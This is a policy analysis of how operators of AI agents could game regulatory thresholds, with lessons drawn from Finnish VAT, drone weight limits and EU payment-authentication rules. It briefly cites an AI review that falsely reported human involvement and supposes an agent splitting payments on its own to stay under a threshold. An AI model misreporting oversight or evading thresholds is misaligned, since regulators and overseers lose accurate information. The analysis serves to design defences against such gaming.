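### Four routes open to agent operators

An operator could stay below a threshold by splitting its activity across several payments, accounts, agents or suppliers. If it were close to a limit on the number of agents, it could also have one registered agent start many sub-agents. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, so a regulator might have to rely on the operator's count.

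An operator could stay in a lower tier by **declaring a milder purpose** where the tier depends on its own description, as it partly does under the EU's self-assessment route. A firm could describe a recruitment agent as a tool for organising documents. As with the French headcounts, the description may go unchallenged if nobody has independent information to check it against.

**Nominal human approval** could move an agent to a lighter tier under a rule based on autonomy. An employee who approves 600 payments an hour spends six seconds on each. Inspecting the agent's code, as Cihon and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy, could confirm that an approval step exists but not that anyone reads the invoices. An automated review of the records may also report human involvement where there was none, as Claude did in Anthropic's study. An inspector could learn more by planting a few false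 invoices and seeing whether the employee rejects them.

**Moving to self-run software** removes the deployer, the only outside party that can see everything the agent does. A company that runs its own agent may still have to keep logs, but nobody else has a copy to check them against. If the law exempts private individuals, a small trader could also claim that the agent is for personal use. In 2024 Chan and colleagues expected much of agents' activity to go through deployers, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. An operator who left a deployer therefore had to accept a weaker model, but that disadvantage shrinks as downloadable models improve.

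### Whether a gradual scale would help

One response is to replace the step at 1,000 euros with a duty that grows gradually with the size of the payment. This gives operators less reason to avoid payments just above the threshold, but it doesn't stop them from splitting payments. The table compares the step with two invented alternatives, in which larger payments require more detailed and expensive records.

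| Cost of the record | One payment of €1,200 | Two payments of €600 | Saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 from €1,000 upwards | €5 | €0 | €5 |
| 0.5% of the amount above €1,000 | €1 | €0 | €1 |
| 0.4% of the whole amount | €4.80 | €4.80 | €0 |

The second scale can increase the incentive to split large payments. A 20,000-euro invoice would need a record costing 95 euros, so dividing it into 21 parts would save far more than it would under the step.

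Only the third scale removes the incentive, and it does so by abolishing the exemption. A 40-euro grocery order would need a record costing 16 cents. The problem is a general one. If C is the cost of the record for a payment, splitting never saves money only if

C(a + b) ≤ C(a) + C(b)

for any two amounts a and b. When both parts are exempt, the right-hand side is zero, so the whole payment must be free of the duty too. Since an operator can divide any payment into small enough parts, a scale can't exempt small payments, burden large ones and also withstand free splitting. It needs some way to add the parts back together.

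Evidence from Finland shows another limit of gradual scales. Firms there didn't have to report or pay VAT if annual sales were below 8,500 euros, and many stayed just under that figure. In 2004 Finland began phasing the tax in above the threshold. For a firm with sales of 10,000 euros and no deductible expenses, the bill fell from 2,200 euros to 250. But Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2016) found in *The Effects of Size-Based Regulation on Small Firms* that firms clustered below the threshold as much as before.

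It fell sharply only after 2010, when Finland let small firms report yearly instead of monthly and made the tax relief easier to claim. Harju and colleagues estimated that reporting cost a small firm about 1,600 euros a year, nearly a fifth of its sales at the threshold. Paperwork seems to have deterred these firms more than the tax did.

This applies directly to visibility requirements, which are mostly paperwork. A gradual scale wouldn't help much if an operator still had to build a logging system on crossing the threshold. The first tier above the exemption should therefore be very easy to join, perhaps by relying on records that the agent's software keeps automatically.

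Harju and colleagues found no systematic splitting, and concluded that the Finnish firms had limited their actual sales. About 90% of the firms near the threshold had a single owner, who may have thought a second company was not worth the trouble. Operators who can split with software may therefore do it more often than the Finnish firms did.

### Aggregation, audits and duties on others

Aggregation rules directly address splitting. If a rule adds up all payments to the same supplier within 30 days, two payments of 600 euros count as 1,200 and the operator must keep the record. The period has to be long enough to deter operators from waiting it out, but a very long one would also cover ordinary household spending. A family that spends 40 euros a week at one supermarket reaches only 160 euros in four weeks but passes 1,000 euros after about six months.

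Financial regulators already add up trades under common control, and some payment rules use cumulative limits. For invoices, a simpler option is to apply the threshold to the amount owed rather than to each payment. The firm's duties would then stay the same even if it paid a 20,000-euro invoice in 21 parts. To avoid the rule, it would need the supplier to issue 21 invoices, which is harder to arrange and leaves evidence with the supplier.

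**Random audits** can make splitting unprofitable even if most of it goes undetected. If inspectors catch one split payment in 1,000, a fine above 4,950 euros outweighs the 4.95 euros saved on each. But a single 600-euro payment looks normal on its own, so the audit has to cover the operator's other payments too, and an exempt operator may have kept no records of them. Inspectors would then need bank statements or suppliers' invoices, much as Askenazy and colleagues needed payroll records.

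Audits should also include operators that appear small. Junttila, Koivisto and Nivala (2024), in *Improving VAT Compliance by Switching Who Remits the Tax*, point out that firms may hide both sales and costs to look smaller, because larger firms tend to attract more audits.

A general anti-avoidance rule would let a regulator treat several transactions as one if the operator split them mainly to escape a duty. Such a rule is more flexible than a list of forbidden arrangements. Japan's law had specific provisions against splitting companies, but Onji judged that a group could easily avoid them by changing a new company's financing, ownership or activities.

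It would be hard to prove that an operator split payments to stay below a threshold, since firms also have innocent reasons to pay in instalments. An agent might even split payments without being told to, for example because a manager asked it to keep administrative costs down. A rule about intentions might not cover this, so it would be better to test whether the payments belonged to one purchase.

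**Duties on the counterparty** take the decision away from the operator. Junttila and colleagues studied such a change in Finnish construction, where subcontractors had been able to charge VAT and keep it while the buyer reclaimed the same amount from the state. From 2011 the buyer had to account for the tax on these sales instead. Construction firms' reported VAT rose by 5% relative to that of firms in other sectors, although the change covered only about 20% of construction sales.

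The change probably worked because many of the buyers were large companies with less opportunity or reason to cheat. A few companies with annual sales above 10 million euros reported 67% of the payments under the new system. The equivalent for agents would be to put the duty on banks, payment companies and big marketplaces, which are few and already keep records.

The comparison isn't exact, because the 2011 change moved the duty to pay rather than the duty to report. Finland extended contractors' reporting duties in 2013 and 2014, and Junttila and colleagues found that this raised reported payroll taxes and withheld income tax but not VAT. Extra reporting by counterparties may therefore reveal some kinds of hidden activity and not others. A counterparty that benefits from the avoidance may also help with it. A duty on counterparties doesn't remove the need to link transactions, because 21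 shops that each receive 950 euros from the same operator would each see one exempt payment.

### Adding up activity that nobody has identified

Aggregation requires someone to know which actions belong to the same operator, so a regulator would have to identify an operator to check whether it qualifies for an exempt tier. But exempt tiers often exist to spare small operators from identifying themselves. If the 500 agents that place 40-euro orders carry no identifier because each order is small, nobody can discover that together they spend 20,000 euros.

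Linking related actions can be hard even for a company that processes every request. Anthropic could group tool calls into sessions only in Claude Code, its own product. Elsewhere it could tell customers apart, but a customer may be a company whose agents serve thousands of people. Adding up activity by customer would combine all those users, and examining requests one at a time would not show which ones belong to the same task. Anthropic calls for research across the industry into linking requests without sacrificing privacy.

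An identifier used only for adding up could reveal much less than a name. It would need three properties:

- It stays the same for as long as the rule adds up activity.
- One operator can't easily obtain several.
- Somebody can combine the totals from different counterparties.

A bare "this is an agent" mark has none of these. A separate pseudonym for each shop, issued by the user's bank, could have all three if the bank knows which pseudonyms belong together. Each shop would send the bank only a monthly total for each pseudonym, and the bank would check whether the operator's combined total had reached 1,000 euros.

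A family that already pays with that bank's card would lose little additional privacy. The bank already knows that they spent 160 euros at the supermarket, and would now also learn that an agent did the shopping. The supermarket would see that the same customer had ordered four times, which the delivery address probably shows anyway. A family that pays some shops by other means would lose more, because the bank would learn about spending it couldn't see before.

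A rule could reduce this loss by having shops report only totals above 250 euros a month. The family's 160 euros would then stay in the supermarket's records. But an operator could spend 240 euros at each of five shops, 1,200 euros in all, without any of them reporting it. Splitting spending this way would be easy when buying common goods but impossible when paying one supplier's invoice, so the gap might be acceptable.

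The bank's records would still need protection. Chan and colleagues suggest restricting investigators to approved queries and having users or their representatives control the data through a trust. The trust could hold the totals and disclose only whether a given pseudonym's operator had passed the threshold. An investigator would need a further reason to see the operator's name.

Stopping one operator from collecting several identifiers is harder. Someone with accounts at five banks could get a set of pseudonyms from each and keep every total below 1,000 euros. The banks could prevent this by comparing their customers, but that would require a shared number for each person and would create something close to a central list of everyone who uses an agent. Comparing only business customers would keep families off the list and still catch most large commercial fleets, but it would miss a fraudster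 who used several personal accounts.

A legitimate deployer with 500 customers raises the opposite problem, because its combined spending would look like one large operation. The deployer could show otherwise by reporting how many separate users it has and how many passed the threshold. An auditor could check those numbers against the deployer's accounts without giving the regulator any names.

The same scheme would intrude more on privacy outside payments. Web browsing doesn't go through a bank, so adding up someone's browsing would create a new record of their interests. The stakes of browsing are usually too low to justify that. Mass emails are easier to add up, because the email provider can count the messages from each account without sharing the total with anyone.

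A bank could also apply a payment threshold without an agent identifier by adding up all the money that leaves an account, whether a person or an agent sends it. This would work even for a self-run agent that passes as its owner. But a family that paid 1,100 euros in rent would cross the threshold even if its agent had bought nothing.

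## What drone and card-payment thresholds show about gaming

Drones and card payments have had thresholds for years, so they show how companies respond when a duty begins at a fixed number. Drone makers reduced the weight of their products to just under a limit, and the UK later lowered its limit because light drones had become so capable. European payment rules add small payments together and let payment companies skip more checks while their fraud rates stay low. Together, these rules make it much less useful to split a payment into smaller ones to stay under a threshold.

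### Where the 250-gram limit came from

In October 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a task force to recommend which small drones should be exempt from registration. Its 25 members included drone makers, retailers, airline pilots and police chiefs, and they had three days of meetings to agree. FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) sets out their calculation, which covers only the risk of a drone failing in flight and falling on somebody.

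1. **Choose a level of harm.** The task force took from earlier research that an object hitting someone's head with 80 joules of energy has a 30% chance of killing them.
2. **Work out how fast a drone falls.** A falling drone stops accelerating when air resistance balances its weight. The task force assumed a drone measuring 10 by 20 centimetres, with a drag coefficient of 0.3.
3. **Convert the energy into a weight.** On those assumptions, a 250-gram drone falls at about 25 metres per second and lands with roughly 80 joules.
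4. **Estimate how often such a drone would kill someone.** The task force assumed one failure every 100 flight hours over a crowded city, with a fifth of people outdoors and exposed.

The last step multiplies the drone's area in square metres by the number of people per square metre, the share exposed and the chance of death, then divides by the hours between failures:

0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour.

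That is less than one death per 20 million flight hours. The task force judged this risk acceptable because it was about 1,000 times lower than the actual risk in general aviation, which includes private flying. It was still higher than the level regulators accept for airlines.

But this comparison gave little reason to choose 250 grams in particular. If every hit were fatal, the same formula would give one death in about 6.4 million hours, still some 320 times safer than general aviation. A much heavier drone of the same size would also have passed. Lawfare notes that the task force gave no risk figures for other weights. The limit depended mainly on the choice of 80 joules in the first step. *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017) points out that this choice meant accepting a 30% chance of death for an unprotected person in the drone's path.

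The members disagreed about the 250-gram threshold. Some thought it was so low that registration would cover toys and people would take it less seriously, while others wanted no exemption at all. Groups representing crewed aircraft worried that the calculation ignored mid-air collisions, for which nobody had enough data.

They chose 250 grams for registration only, and asked the FAA not to base flying restrictions on it unless safety required that. *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released* (2016) reports that less than five months later, another FAA committee proposed 250 grams as the limit for the lowest of four injury-risk categories. A threshold for AI agents could also be adopted for other purposes, so whoever sets one should record which harm it measures.

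### Drones that weigh 249 grams

The FAA adopted the 250-gram registration limit for recreational drones. It later required drones that must be registered to broadcast their identity and location in flight, a rule known as remote identification. A drone of 250 grams or less is therefore exempt from both requirements if its owner flies it only for recreation, but both apply if the owner uses it for paid work. An inspector can check a drone's weight with a kitchen scale but can't easily check why someone is flying it.

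Makers designed drones to weigh just under the limit. The Chinese company DJI released the Mavic Mini in 2019 at 249 grams. In Japan, where the limit was then 200 grams, DJI sold a 199-gram version with a smaller battery.

Making drones lighter reduced the risk that the task force had measured. On its assumptions, the energy of a falling drone rises with the square of its weight, so slimming a 500-gram drone to 249 grams cuts the energy from about 330 joules to 83. The maker also hides nothing, unlike a firm that under-reports its staff or splits a payment. A maker that trims a drone from 251 grams to 249 gets the same exemption for cutting the energy by less than 2%, but any fixed threshold allows this.

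Weight is only a rough guide to how badly a drone could injure someone. If a 249-gram drone had half the area that the task force assumed, it would meet less air resistance and land with about twice the energy. Owners can also add a camera or a heavier battery after buying a drone, so the task force counted the weight of everything on board at take-off.

The more serious problem is that making a drone lighter does not reduce harms unrelated to a fall, such as filming through a bedroom window, which a 249-gram drone can do as well as a heavier one.

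### Why the UK moved to 100 grams

This was much of the reason the UK changed its rules. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) warned in its consultation, *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2023), that drones below 250 grams were becoming more capable and easier to buy. It worried that people would use them to enter restricted airspace, fly dangerously close to others or collect personal data unlawfully. In its reply to the consultation, *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025), it concluded that the 250-gram limit might have suited the past but no longer suited the market.

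Since 1 January 2026, anyone who flies a drone of 100 grams or more outdoors has had to pass a free online theory test. DroneXL (2025) reports that the new limit covers nearly every camera drone on sale, including DJI's Mini series.

The change is less sweeping than "a lower registration threshold" suggests, because owners of most camera drones below 250 grams already had to register.

| Drone | Duties before 2026 | Duties since January 2026 |
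|---|---|---|
| Below 100 g, with a camera, not a toy | Registration | None |
| 100–249 g, without a camera, not a toy | None | Test |
| 100–249 g, with a camera, not a toy | Registration | Registration and test |
| 100–249 g, with a camera, sold as a toy | None | Registration and test |
| 250 g or more | Registration and test | Registration and test |

The main new duty is the test, and the lightest camera drones now face fewer duties than before. The UK also removed an exemption for toys, which was easier to game than a weight threshold. A drone's legal status as a toy had depended partly on whether its advertising or packaging would attract children, so a maker could have changed that status by changing the packaging.

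The published evidence for choosing 100 grams is fairly thin. The CAA cited 5,005 reports to police of worrying drone flights between January and early October 2023, up 10% on the year before, but they covered drones of every weight. A survey found that only 21% of drone users could name the 400-foot height limit without prompting, which supports wider testing but not any particular weight threshold. About 70% of consultation respondents who gave a view opposed extending the test to lighter drones, though most responses came from model aircraft flyers.

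Remote identification is taking longer. According to T3, it became mandatory in January 2026 for new drones in the UK's classes 1 to 3, which are heavier than the Mini series. The CAA's *Opinion and Instruction Document* recommends extending it to camera drones of 100 grams or more from January 2028. Until then, a 249-gram camera drone can fly without broadcasting who owns it.

The UK's experience suggests reviewing thresholds for AI agents often, even when operators report honestly. The UK rules caught up with lighter drones about ten years after the US task force's report, and agents are improving much faster than drones did.

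### How Europe counts small payments

EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The payer must give at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks and other payment companies skip this check in several situations.

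One exemption covers online payments of up to 30 euros. It applies only while the payer's earlier payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five.

This makes splitting a purchase a nuisance for the buyer. Suppose someone divides a 1,200-euro purchase into 40 payments of 30 euros, and the bank uses the 100-euro limit. The first four payments go through unchecked, but they total 120 euros, so the bank checks the fifth and restarts the count. The buyer faces eight checks, compared with one for a single payment.

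A thief with stolen card details could still take 120 euros before the first check, then move on to another card. The counter limits the loss on each card but doesn't link thefts across cards.

### Exemptions that a company can lose

A payment company can also earn an exemption for larger online payments by keeping fraud low. The regulation's annex sets three ceilings on payment size, with stricter fraud limits for larger payments.

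| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate allowed for cards | Highest fraud rate allowed for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

To use the exemption, the company must have a low fraud rate and score each payment in real time. It can't use the exemption if it spots a warning sign such as unusual spending, malware or an abnormal location.

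The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type over 90 days. It includes payments that the company authenticated, and fraud counts even if someone recovers the money. A company whose rate rises above the limit must tell its regulator immediately. If the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, the company loses the exemption for that range of payments until the rate has been back within the limit for a full quarter.

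Auditors review the method and the figures every year. An outside auditor must do this review in the first year and at least every three years after that. Companies therefore have less freedom to choose their own tier than providers that declare their systems low-risk under the EU's AI Act.

A company can still game the measure to some extent by adding safer payments to lower its overall fraud rate. Suppose it handles 100 million euros of risky card payments, of which 0.2% are fraudulent, and 300 million of safer ones with a fraud rate of 0.02%. Its overall rate is 0.065%, slightly too high for the 250-euro ceiling. If it takes on another 200 million euros of the safer payments, the rate falls to 0.05% and it qualifies, although the risky payments are no safer than before.

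### What the fraud figures can show

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish fraud figures for payments with and without authentication. Their latest report, the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, covers payments up to the end of 2024.

| | Card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud in 2024 | €1.3 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Fraud as a share of all payments by value | 0.033% | 0.001% |
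| Share of electronic payments authenticated, by value | About 64% | 77% |
| Fraud rate without authentication | Twice the authenticated rate within the European Economic Area | Below the authenticated rate |

Neither the comparison for cards, where skipping the check seems dangerous, nor the one for credit transfers, where it seems safe, shows the effect of the check itself, because the checked and unchecked payments differ in too many other ways.

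Banks tend to authenticate the larger and riskier credit transfers, which attract more fraud. Many of the exempt transfers are between a customer's own accounts or go through secure company systems. Fraudsters can also trick people into approving a payment themselves, which accounted for more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value. EBA (2025) says this kind of manipulation is growing and needs other remedies.

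Many unauthenticated card payments don't use an exemption. Of the online card payments made without authentication in 2024, only 29% used the exemption for companies with low fraud rates. Another 22% were payments that the merchant started under an arrangement the customer had already approved, such as a subscription. The doubled fraud rate therefore doesn't show that the exemptions caused more fraud. A better test would be to authenticate a random half of the payments that qualify for an exemption and compare the fraud rates of the two halves.

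Companies reported 26% of unauthenticated online card payments as outside the authentication rules altogether, which is the figure most relevant to gaming. Some payments, such as telephone orders, are outside the rules. But the EBA had already clarified that ordinary card payments fall within them, and the EBA and ECB wrote in a joint report that the high share needs further investigation. If companies mislabelled some of these payments, they avoided the check without having to split any payments.

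The EU is replacing the payment law behind these exemptions. Negotiators provisionally agreed on a new regulation and directive in November 2025, but the 2018 exemptions remain until the new rules apply. According to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*, the change is likely to make payment companies liable for more fraud. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024. Companies that use an exemption are already liable for unauthorised payments, so they have a reason not to skip checks carelessly.

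### What carries over to agents

Weight is a useful measure for drones because an inspector can weigh one without having to trust its owner. Nothing about an agent is as easy to check. The closest equivalents are the payments and messages that banks and email providers can count themselves.

Cumulative counters carry over well to anything a bank or platform can count. They also need less information than many aggregation rules. A bank can apply the 100-euro limit by storing one running total for each customer and resetting it after every check. It doesn't have to work out which payments belonged to the same purchase or whether the customer meant to avoid the rule.

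Basing exemptions on results could help with estimating stakes in advance. A regulator could start a new operator in a heavier tier and move it to a lighter one once its error rate proved low. The operator would then gain from making its agents more reliable rather than from describing them as harmless. This approach suits frequent, visible mistakes such as wrong orders, but not rare catastrophes.

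### What doesn't carry over

The stakes of an agent's action can't be measured as simply as a drone's weight or a payment's amount. A 30-euro payment can't directly cost the payer much more than 30 euros, but the harm from an email has no such limit. Even a payment's amount can understate the stakes, because buying a 25-euro domain name that imitates a bank's could be the first step in a large fraud.

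The European rules exempt small payments from authentication, which is meant to stop bad payments, but not from record-keeping, which helps people understand them afterwards. Payment companies must make every transaction traceable with a session identifier, a transaction number and timestamps, so a customer who spots a strange 20-euro payment on a statement can still ask the bank to look into it.

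The payment rules are therefore a poor precedent for letting small agents go unrecorded. They come closer to setting a minimum record-keeping requirement for everyone. The exemptions also depend on recording every payment, since a company couldn't otherwise calculate its fraud rate.

Convenience is also a weaker reason to exempt small actions from logging than to exempt small payments from authentication, because authentication interrupts the payer and logging doesn't. Privacy is still a good reason to keep small actions out of logs.

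### The grocery agent and the 500-agent operator

A regulator could adapt the payment design to activity logs. Every order would have a basic record of the time, shop and amount, and the counter would determine which orders also needed a full log of the agent's inputs and tool calls.

Under the limits for online payments, each of the household's 40-euro grocery orders would need a full log because it exceeds 30 euros. The European limits for contactless payments in shops, 50 euros per payment and 150 euros cumulatively, would suit the family better. The first four orders would need only the basic record. By the fifth, the earlier orders would total 160 euros, so the agent would keep a full log and restart the count. A family that orders every week would need about ten full logs a year instead of 52.

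If each of the operator's 500 agents had its own counter, the operator could place 2,000 orders worth 80,000 euros before any agent had to keep a full log, then replace the agents and start again from zero. If the counter were attached to the operator's payment account instead, every fifth order would need a full log, or 100 of every 500. Starting new agents wouldn't help the operator avoid these logs, but opening new accounts would, unless the banks could connect them.

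This design has an advantage if the 500 agents serve 500 different families. One order in five would still need a full log, so a large company's customers would lose about as much privacy as a family running its own agent. The regulator wouldn't have to decide whether the orders belonged to one business or many households.

However, an operator that knows which order will need a full log could save its suspicious orders for the other four. Choosing one order in five at random would prevent this and require the same number of full logs on average. The bank or shop should make the choice, since an operator could repeat the draw until its order wasn't chosen.

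With good results, the operator might also earn a lighter duty, such as keeping a full log for only one order in 20. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 orders in a row without a mistake. At 500 orders a day, it could do that within a day, while the family would need nearly six years.

Outcome-based exemptions therefore favour large operators, although many supporters of tiers want to spare small ones. A company that provides agents to many families could pool their results, but a family running its own agent would have to rely on the counter. The large operator's 300 orders are also weaker evidence than they look, because agents that share a model can all fail together. A regulator should measure results over several months, as the payment rules do over 90 days.

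An error rate based on refunds and complaints also misses mistakes that no one notices. If each agent overpays by 2 euros per order and no customer complains, the operator has a measured error rate of zero and gets the lightest duty. An auditor could find the overpayments by comparing a random sample of orders with the shops' prices on the day of purchase, but only if the basic records include what each agent bought.
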